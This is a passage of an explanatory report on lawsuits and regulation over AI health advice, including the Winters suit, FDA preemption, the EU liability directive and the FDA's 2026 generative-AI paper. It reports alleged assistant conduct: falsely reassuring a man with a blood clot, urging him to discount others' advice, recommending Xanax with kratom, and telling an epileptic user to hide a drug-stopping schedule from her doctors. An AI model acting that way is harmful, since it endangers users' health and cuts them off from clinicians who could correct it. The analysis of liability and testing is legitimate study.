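OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. The law applies much more clearly to a forum where a stranger recommends bed rest than to an assistant that writes the recommendation itself. The defence would be stronger if ChatGPT had only quoted a website.

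### What would make ChatGPT defective?

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Tech Justice Law argues under the first test that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis. That argument has little to do with a missed blood clot, and the lawyers may have carried it over from another suit. They could have argued more simply that consumers don't expect an assistant to tell a man who can't stand up that he needs eight more episodes.

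Showing that a safer design was possible helps with the second test. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. But recognising lyrics is easier than recognising an emergency, and ending the conversation on June 10 would have left Winters on the floor with no advice. A better example would be the fixed rules for red-flag symptoms that symptom checkers have used for years. Such a rule could have made ChatGPT tell him to call an ambulance.

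The parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, may find this element easier to prove. Their suit alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Earlier versions of ChatGPT had sometimes refused questions about drug use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*. If that is correct, the parents can point to an earlier version as the safer design.

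One wrong answer doesn't show that an assistant is defective, because even an excellent one will make mistakes among millions of answers. Winters alleges a more systematic failure across hundreds of messages over several weeks. His lawyers cite the Mount Sinai finding that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies as evidence that GPT-4o often misled patients. That finding rests on only two cases and concerns a different model, in a product launched six months after Winters's embolism. The Oxford trial did test GPT-4o, and people who used the model often chose the wrong level of care, which would help Winters. But so did the control group, which would help OpenAI.

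### "Check important info"

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers that were known or knowable when it sold the product. ChatGPT displayed a notice that it "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. OpenAI also relies on its terms of service, but these are a weak defence to a claim of physical injury from a defective product, because California courts generally don't let a company escape that liability by contract. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign. OpenAI could still use its terms as evidence that Winters knew the risk.

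The dispute will therefore probably depend on whether the warning was adequate. Winters alleges that ChatGPT advised him to consult a professional less often the more he used it. The complaint mentions a passing suggestion in June to discuss his fears with a neurologist, and a remark that medication could help "with a skilled provider". Hansen thus goes slightly too far in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* by writing that, apart from one early conversation, ChatGPT never told Winters to seek a doctor's opinion.

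Even so, a general notice at the bottom of the screen is poor protection against a specific reassurance above it. Someone who reads that his groin pain is "not something dangerous" has little reason to think he should check that information. A jury could reasonably decide that the reassurance cancelled the warning.

### Would better advice have saved him?

Causation may be the hardest element to prove, because the complaint gives two medical explanations that don't fit together easily. One is that weeks in the recliner caused the clots, in which case the advice to rest created the danger. The other is that small clots may already have been causing his dizziness when ChatGPT gave the advice, in which case the harm came from delay. Both could be partly true, since more clots could have formed while he rested. OpenAI will want experts to distinguish the two explanations.

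For the delay, Winters must show that good advice would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose there was an 80% chance that he would have followed advice to go to hospital, an 80% chance that doctors would then have found a clot, and a 90% chance that treatment would have prevented the embolism:

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 58%

That is enough to win on this point. If the chance of his going was only 60%, the result would be 43%, and he would lose even though better advice would have given him a real chance of avoiding the embolism. OpenAI can argue for lower figures because Winters had lost patience with doctors and the emergency crew had found him stable on June 8.

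OpenAI can also blame the user. In the case of a California teenager who killed himself, OpenAI told the court that the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Against Winters, it could point out that he ignored church members who wanted him to go to hospital, and that his wife is a registered nurse. Winters says ChatGPT persuaded him to discount other people's advice. In California, a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces the award but doesn't eliminate it. If a jury set the damages at $2 million and found Winters 40% responsible, he would get $1.2 million.

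A suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, tests this defence differently. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that she should have checked with her doctors. But her parents still have to prove that stopping the drug contributed to her death, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication. Her dose allegedly fell from 400 mg a day to zero, and no court has yet tested whether that played a part (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

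Winters needed intensive care and rehabilitation, and says he also lost his job and his home. His lawyers have asked for damages under statutes meant for the estates of people who have died, a mistake they can probably correct. Punitive damages are harder to get, because he must show that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety.

### Suing over the promise of safety

State attorneys general can avoid the problem of causation by suing over what OpenAI told the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued the company in separate state courts on October 14, 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states also argue that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm.

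These suits resemble the Federal Trade Commission's cases against the skin-photo apps. A state has to show that the company's claims were misleading, but it doesn't have to establish what a particular patient would have done with better advice. Published error rates for health advice would be useful evidence for either side. Nine state courts are considering many of the same claims, so OpenAI could win in some states and lose in others.

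### What FDA clearance changes

A medical device maker may have a defence that OpenAI lacks, which courts call preemption. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The strength of this defence depends on how the device reached the market.

| Route to market | What the FDA examines | Injury claims under state law |
|---|---|---|
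| Premarket approval | Whether a high-risk device is safe and effective | Mostly barred |
| 510(k) clearance | Whether the device is equivalent to one on sale | Mostly allowed |
| De Novo | Whether special controls can make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | Less settled |
| No FDA review | Nothing | No device preemption |

The first row comes from *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court reasoned that a jury that found the approved design defective would in effect be imposing a different requirement from the FDA's. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules and state law imposes the same duty.

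In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker, the Supreme Court allowed claims against a device with 510(k) clearance because that route tests equivalence to an existing device and imposes few requirements on the particular design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on a 510(k) review. Apple's hypertension alert came through the 510(k) route, so federal law probably wouldn't preempt claims by a user whose watch missed her high blood pressure. She would still have to contend with the alert's published sensitivity of 41% and the warning that not receiving an alert doesn't rule out hypertension.

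De Novo devices are in between. Their special controls are specific federal requirements, so a maker can argue that a jury may not add to them. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), where detailed FDA rules on tampon warnings barred a claim that the warning should have been stronger. But special controls are often general, and a rule that an app must state that no contraceptive is 100% effective doesn't clearly prevent a state from requiring more. Natural Cycles is a more complicated case because the original app came through De Novo and the 2026 version through 510(k), with the same special controls.

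### A pregnancy at a stated risk of 7%

Suppose a woman becomes pregnant while using a contraceptive app whose maker truthfully disclosed a typical-use failure rate of 7% a year. Her pregnancy alone doesn't show a defect, because the maker warned that some users would become pregnant. She would need evidence of something worse than the disclosed risk, such as a software fault that showed red days as green.

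The app's records could help her if they show that she conceived on a green day. She could then blame the algorithm, but the maker would answer that it had disclosed a small rate of wrongly marked green days. If she had unprotected sex on a red day, the app's warning was correct. In the data behind the FDA's 2018 decision, only about 9% of pregnancies came from days the app had wrongly marked green.

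Her case is much stronger if the maker misstated the rate, for example by advertising 1% when the true figure was 7%. She could then argue that she would have chosen another method had she known the true rate, and what she can prove would depend on which method that was.

| Method she would have used | Yearly failure rate | Share of the app's pregnancies it would have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | About 0.1% | 99% |
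| Invented method | 4% | 43% |
| Condoms | 13% | None |

If courts decided on these averages alone, she would win only if the alternative had a failure rate below 3.5%, half the app's rate. A woman who would have used condoms was misled just as badly but was probably no worse off. Preemption is also a weaker defence here, because federal law already forbids false labelling and a state ban adds no further requirement.

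### The EU directive

Companies selling software in the European Union will soon face broader product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly makes software a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The new rules will therefore cover a model launched in Europe in 2027 but not GPT-4o's answers from 2025.

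A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and, if it is meant to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so. A glucose app meant to warn of night-time lows would fail in this way if it missed one, but users would be entitled to expect less if the maker had disclosed that the app detects 55% of lows. The maker can't exclude liability by contract, but liability can be reduced if the user was also at fault.

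Injured people must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each of the following steps easier:

- Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must also presume a defect.
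- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut all these presumptions. The disclosure rule could matter most to someone in Winters' position, since only the company has the internal tests showing how often a model rates blood clots as less urgent than they are.

The directive leaves open whether it covers an AI assistant's wrong answers, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's highest court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The better view is that an assistant's answers are the software's output, as a wrong glucose forecast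 is, but an AI company will probably argue that they are like the newspaper's advice. If a court agreed with the company, assistants would largely escape the directive while glucose apps would not.

### Does liability encourage refusals?

People sue over advice they received but rarely over advice an assistant declined to give. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users with a dangerous condition, half would seek care in time without any advice.

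| | Assistant refuses to answer | Assistant gives good but imperfect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Seek care in time | 500 | 800 |
| Don't seek care in time | 500 | 200 |
| Could blame the assistant's advice | 0 | Up to 200 |

The second assistant gets 300 more people to medical care but exposes its maker to up to 200 lawsuits. A company that cared only about its legal bills would have its assistant refuse to answer or send everyone to a doctor. The order Winters wants would require ChatGPT to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment. This could stop it from giving false reassurance, but also from telling someone with a swollen calf that it might be a blood clot.

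Courts can reduce this incentive by judging the quality of the advice instead of the outcome alone. If the assistant had told Winters "a clot is unlikely but possible, and you should see a doctor today" and he had stayed home anyway, he would have had a weak case. The alleged advice was indefensible because it set a threshold of eight to ten episodes, apparently without evidence. A court can therefore rule for Winters without penalising honest uncertainty.

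Liability gives companies reasons both to measure their errors and to avoid measuring them. Records showing that the events an assistant rates at 5% happen 5% of the time would help its maker defend a lawsuit over a single wrong prediction. If those events happen 20% of the time, the records would help the plaintiff instead, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have them. The rule that makers must warn of knowable dangers partly counteracts this, because a company can't excuse itself by choosing not to look. The EU's disclosure rule covers only evidence the company already has, so it would be more useful alongside a separate duty to test.

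## The FDA's 2026 proposal and the rules for general-purpose assistants

In the United States, a company usually has to test health software before selling it only if the software is a medical device. A contraceptive app is a medical device, but a general-purpose assistant usually isn't, even if it gives the same woman a similar answer to the same question. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, but it didn't settle which assistants are devices.

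### Which software falls outside device law

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. The statute also covers products meant to affect how the body functions, so contraceptives can be devices even though pregnancy isn't a disease. The maker's purpose matters more than the technology, so the FDA would probably never review an ovulation algorithm in a diary app that only helped women plan around their periods.

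The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five categories of software from medical device law, including administrative tools and electronic patient records. Two of the exemptions could matter for health advice. One covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its general-wellness policy, the FDA also chooses not to apply device rules to low-risk wellness products. One product can have both device features and wellness features. Dexcom's glucose sensors are devices, but in 2024 the company added a generative AI feature that turns a user's data into personalised wellness recommendations. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature didn't need FDA review before launch.

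The exemption for decision-support software has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software. Congress in effect treated the professional as the safety check. A patient can't provide that check, so the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

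The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026. Decision-support software for doctors may now give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency had previously expected a list of options. Wearables may now estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes without FDA review if they don't diagnose anything. Apple's hypertension alert still needs clearance because it names a disease. The revisions didn't extend the decision-support exemption to software for patients.

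### "Can I have unprotected sex today?"

A woman could put this question to Natural Cycles by opening the app, or type it into ChatGPT along with her cycle dates.

| | Natural Cycles | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's stated purpose | Preventing pregnancy | Answering questions on any subject |
| Does the wellness exemption fit? | No, the answer is for contraception | No, for the same reason |
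| Does the decision-support exemption fit? | No, the user isn't a health professional | No, for the same reason |
| Result | Moderate-risk device with special controls | Not regulated as a device |

The two exemptions fit the assistant's answer no better than they fit the app's. The assistant falls outside device law only because its maker doesn't offer it as a contraceptive.

The two answers can differ greatly. Suppose the woman usually ovulates on day 14 of her cycle, with a standard deviation of two days, and she asks on day 8. An assistant that reasons from the average would place her fertile window on days 9 to 14 and might tell her that today is probably safe. Under Natural Cycles' more cautious rule, her last green day before ovulation would be day 2. If her ovulation dates follow a bell curve, the chance that day 8 is fertile is about 40%. A good assistant might explain this, but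 its maker isn't required to show that it does.

Advertising and design also count as evidence of intended use, so a disclaimer like the one for ChatGPT Health doesn't by itself establish that a product has no medical purpose. The FDA could reasonably argue that ChatGPT Health has one because it links to medical records and physicians worked on its triage advice. That argument would be weaker against an assistant that its maker never promoted for health. The agency hasn't tested the argument so far, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview.

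### Two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency proposes judging each function by what it does and how serious the consequences could be if it is wrong.

One axis has four levels of independence: giving non-directive information, directing the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis runs from limited to severe harm. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only provides information.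 Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes with an international standard for device safety that considers the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because independence affects only part of the probability:

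expected harm = chance the advice is wrong × chance the user follows it × harm if she does

The FDA's axes cover the last two factors, and the first has to come from testing. The formula also shows why advice to patients may need more control. If an assistant wrongly tells 2% of users to wait and 80% of them do, 1.6% of all users wait when they shouldn't. If a doctor read the advice first and caught three-quarters of the errors, the share would fall to 0.4%.

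The FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk because patients are less able to tell whether an answer is reliable, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency raises the same concern about generalist doctors who use software meant for specialists.

Here is how an assistant's answers might fall on the two axes. The placements are illustrative, not the FDA's.

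| Answer | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Calf pain can come from a strain or, less often, a clot" | Non-directive | Possibly severe, but the user still has to decide |
| "Your calf can wait until Monday" | Directs action | Severe if there is a clot |
| "You can have unprotected sex today" | Directs action | Unplanned pregnancy |
| Assistant books a routine appointment by itself | Acts alone | Limited, unless the case is urgent |

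Triage advice about a possible clot therefore belongs near the high-risk end, although the assistant takes no action itself. The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't move it to a lower level. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can gradually become a treatment plan. Scott Winters alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT followed this pattern.

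Over-triage also counts as harm. Otherwise, a maker could get a perfect safety score by sending everyone to an emergency department, much as some skin apps reached high sensitivity by flagging nearly every mole.

### Examining software like a doctor

Ordinary software tests compare a fixed set of inputs with the correct outputs. Generative AI can produce practically unlimited outputs, so no test can cover them all, as Digital Health Insights points out. Medical schools have the same problem because they can't test a student on every possible patient. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from how doctors qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

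The evaluation would begin with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of standard test cases without real patients. The FDA lists ten elements a benchmark could cover, and makers would use those that suit the product. The elements include medical knowledge, follow-up questions, dose calculations, performance across dialects and literacy levels, and consistency when a user rephrases a question. A consistency test would have exposed the contradictory advice about bleeding around the brain in the Oxford trial. Refusing too often or straying outside the product's purpose would count as a failure.

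Makers would have to test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model. This would avoid a weakness of the follow-up to the Mount Sinai study, which tested the companies' models without access to ChatGPT Health itself.

Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods. Each has a particular difficulty with a consumer assistant.

| Method | What happens | Difficulty with a consumer assistant |
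|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software answers inputs from past patients | Past patients were answering someone else's questions |
| Shadow deployment | The software runs during care, but nobody acts on its answers | A user can't reply to an answer she doesn't see |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors play patients | Actors may describe symptoms better than users do |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge real cases | They may not learn what the user did next |
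| Prospective study | The maker follows people as they use the product | Slow and expensive, especially for rare emergencies |

The FDA suggests that a prospective study may not always be necessary. That seems right for advice about poison ivy. For triage, the Oxford trial suggests that the alternatives could be misleading, because simulated patients did much better than real participants.

Makers would also need a standard to compare the software with. The options in the FDA paper include the consensus of a panel of clinicians and a "median clinician in practice". The median clinician is a demanding standard for software, but without the software many users would realistically turn to a web search or their own judgement.

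The FDA asks how large clinical studies should be. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant under-triages fewer than 5% of emergencies, its maker needs at least 59 cases, even if the assistant makes no mistakes, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. For a limit of 1%, the maker needs at least 299. The cases must be different emergencies, because asking about one asthma attack 59 times shows only how the assistant handles that attack.

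### What the FDA asks about uncertainty and understanding

One of the ten elements, in the safety group, covers calibration, uncertainty and when to defer to a clinician. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. The element goes further than the special controls for contraceptive apps, which don't require apps to give a probability for the day.

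Avoiding false confidence about contested facts is only part of calibration. An assistant could acknowledge every scientific controversy and still be wrong in 30% of the cases where it tells a user "this is almost certainly a strain". To find such errors, a benchmark would have to compare how certain the answers sound with the actual outcomes. The FDA could ask for this under the element it has described, but it hasn't committed to any method or limit.

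Another element covers communication and comprehension, including health literacy, coercive language and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). The FDA sets no pass mark here either, though it normally requires 90% for genetic risk tests. A benchmark without human participants can test whether an explanation uses short words, but not whether someone who reads that a clot is "unlikely" will still see a doctor.

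### Less testing before release, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. This may be the most consequential idea in the paper. Makers could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

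Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a model in one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm has a commercial interest because it sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, but its argument is sound for software that changes often. Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will go through with it. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to use that option.

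Reviewing random conversations would be a poor way to find missed emergencies. If emergencies make up 0.5% of health conversations, a sample of 1,000 will include about five. Even if the assistant under-triages 10% of emergencies, there is a 59% chance that reviewers will see no error in those five. They would learn much more from conversations that mention warning signs such as chest pain or a swollen calf. They would also need to find out what happened to the users, which a transcript rarely shows.

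Many products also depend on another company's model, which can change even if the product's maker does nothing. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency details such as its training data sources, known failures in health care and plans for announcing updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a drug company using another firm's gel capsule. The FDA needs to know what is in the capsule, but the capsule maker wants to keep its recipe private.

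According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file wouldn't authorize a model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The files would help the FDA more than users, who couldn't read them. Developers also have little incentive to file, which the agency acknowledges by asking what would make the scheme useful.

### 26 questions and no new rules

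The paper contains 26 questions, which Lenz groups under risk, competency, monitoring, master files, and AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves. They range from fundamental questions, such as whether the competency approach is right, to practical ones, such as whether other software could do part of the monitoring or how a maker should respond when a supplier changes its model.

The discussion paper doesn't change what companies have to do today. The FDA says that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and doesn't set out the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many companies had expected draft guidance and that a formal policy could be years away. After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general, the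 FDA took two years to publish an action plan and several more to issue the main guidance.

Covington also identifies the biggest gap for general-purpose assistants, which is that the FDA doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices. A careful system for grading risk is of little use to someone who asks an assistant about a sore calf if the system doesn't cover that assistant.

The FDA's decisions on individual devices may shape policy in the meantime, but sources disagree on whether it has authorized any that use generative AI. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to follow up with patients between visits. The two accounts may differ only in their definition of a generative AI device, because Innolitics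 describes UpDoc as a conversational system built around a fixed medical protocol. If so, the clearance is a weak precedent for an assistant that generates its own advice.

### More than 500 comments

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented.

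Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes this as a lobbying effort. Making developers responsible would also reduce doctors' exposure to lawsuits. The groups' argument is strongest for consumer assistants, where no doctor is involved. The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for risk-based oversight that leaves room for innovation.

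Some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee more than devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. This would close the regulatory gap between Natural Cycles and ChatGPT, but a regulator would then have to decide which of an assistant's many functions it was responsible for.

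The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of AI models, supports the two axes but wants clearer criteria. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that companies will design for the category boundary instead of the risk if a small difference in wording moves a product into a much stricter category. It also proposes replacing "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is a good suggestion because ChatGPT Health sent every stroke patient to hospital and almost none of the asthma patients, and a general competency score would not show this difference.

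The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It would judge risk by how the output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the advice first. That principle is fair, but it gives little help to the makers of triage assistants. When someone at home reads that her calf symptoms can wait, no one reviews the advice or would catch a mistake later.

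AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposed universal monitoring requirements in comments on an earlier FDA request, arguing that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms", according to Healthcare Dive. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a similar position AdvaMed took in early 2025, when the American College of Radiology was calling for updated pathways. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well.

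### Does the FDA have the authority?

The FDA leaves open whether its proposals fit within existing law. Lenz thinks that the proposals for design and testing before release do fit, but that the FDA may need new powers for monitoring.

Some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates medical products, and the states license doctors. Software that interviews a patient, makes a diagnosis and prescribes a drug does what states allow only licensed people to do. A company selling it might need to satisfy both the FDA and a state medical board, or might argue that neither has authority.

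The competency approach makes this problem more visible, because the FDA would examine software much as a medical board examines a doctor. But the agency has long reviewed software that reads scans, which is also part of a doctor's work. Its authority is probably secure over software sold for a medical purpose, but much less certain over a general-purpose assistant whose maker disclaims any medical purpose.

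### Europe, Britain and the states

European Union device law has no equivalent of the American decision-support exemption. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, so an independent body must review it before sale, even if only doctors will use it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. EU law also explicitly treats products for controlling or supporting conception as medical devices. But the rules depend on the purpose the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a general-purpose assistant can remain outside them, as in the United States.

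The EU's AI Act adds requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight when AI is part of a device that needs independent review. These were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models already have separate duties, such as documenting their models, but these don't include measuring how often an assistant underestimates the urgency of a blood clot.

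In 2023 Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer adapts or promotes it for medical purposes, and that a general-purpose model with no medical claims is unlikely to be one. Britain's current rules, which derive from older European law, let makers of some medical software certify it themselves. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

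American states are approaching the problem through medical licensing rules. California's law against AI implying a medical licence, which Winters' lawyers cite, also covers advertising and lets professional licensing boards act against violations. Because the law does not require accuracy, an assistant could break it by calling itself "Dr." but not by giving wrong advice without a title.

Utah officials went further in a draft bill dated November 24, 2026. It would regulate AI in medical care, require that patients be told when certain systems are in use, and establish whether developers, doctors or health care organisations are legally responsible for errors (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). Clear rules on responsibility could spare injured patients some of the arguments that Winters faces. But if other states write different rules, a company with one nationwide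 assistant may have to follow the strictest of them or vary its advice by state.

### A licence for an assistant

In *JAMA* in 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a framework for licensing medical AI, which the FDA cites in its paper. In a system modelled on the training of doctors, an assistant would pass exams, practise under supervision and be reassessed regularly. The best argument for this is that it suits open-ended work. A board could license an assistant to advise on minor ailments but not on changes to medication. It could also investigate complaints, such as those David Watkins made about Babylon, and suspend the licence if the assistant proved dangerous.

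The main objection is that exams are a weaker test of practical ability for software than for people. A doctor who passes a difficult exam can usually also talk to a patient and recognise an asthma attack. Language models in the Oxford trial passed exam questions on conditions that their users then failed to identify. A developer might also replace a licensed model a month later.

An assistant could also repeat the same mistake with far more people than a doctor could. Different doctors make different errors, and each sees perhaps 20 patients a day. If 300 million people a week ask one assistant about health, and one in 100,000 of them is having a severe asthma attack, a consistent error about such attacks would affect 3,000 people every week. A board would therefore have to act much faster against an assistant than it does against a doctor.

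### A shared exam

A less ambitious option is certification, in which an independent organisation would run the same benchmark on every assistant and publish the scores. Makers could take part whether or not their products were medical devices. Consumers could then compare two assistants' under-triage rates, which they can't do now. The FDA is considering a role for qualified third parties in benchmarking. Innolitics welcomes the idea of a common benchmark because reviewers could compare scores across products, whereas each maker now designs its own test.

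A public benchmark tends to lose its value once developers start training for it. The FDA names three problems: test questions can end up in a model's training data, scores can bunch near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble real patients. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly would help with the first two. The third is harder to fix because a model can go from failing to perfect when researchers change the wording or format of a case, as the Mount Sinai and follow-up tests showed. A certificate could then lead users to trust a score that poorly predicts how the model will perform in their own conversation.

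### Leaving it as general information

Regulators could also continue to treat health answers from general-purpose assistants as information, like a medical website or a library book. The strongest argument for this is that it protects access, because a rule that made assistants refuse medical questions would most hurt people who ask AI because they can't afford a doctor. Expensive testing could also leave the field to a few large companies.

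The objection is that an assistant, unlike a book, can tell a particular woman that she can wait to have her sore calf checked. If nobody has to measure how often the assistant is wrong, neither she nor the regulator can know whether its advice does more good than harm.

The value of access depends on that unknown rate. In the earlier calculation, 68% of people with an emergency went to hospital when they had no assistant, 77% when they had a fairly good one and 62% when they had a poor one. Suppose 10,000 emergencies occur evenly over three years, and it takes one year to find out which kind of assistant people have. This table shows how many more people, on average, would reach hospital under each policy than with no assistant.

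| Chance that the assistant is good | Release, never test | Test first, release only if good | Release, test during use, withdraw if poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 more | 300 more | 350 more |
| 30% | 150 fewer | 180 more | 130 more |

Testing is worthwhile in both rows. Testing during use is best if the assistant is as likely to be good as poor, because people benefit from it in the first year, but testing before release is better if it is probably poor. The FDA's proposal to accept less evidence before release in exchange for more afterward therefore makes sense for products that already look more helpful than harmful, but only if the agency can detect and remove a poor one.

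Hundreds of millions of people already ask ChatGPT and its rivals about health, so it is largely too late to test these assistants before the public uses them. Regulators could still require tests of each new version before it replaces the old one. This would inconvenience users little, because they could keep using the old version in the meantime.
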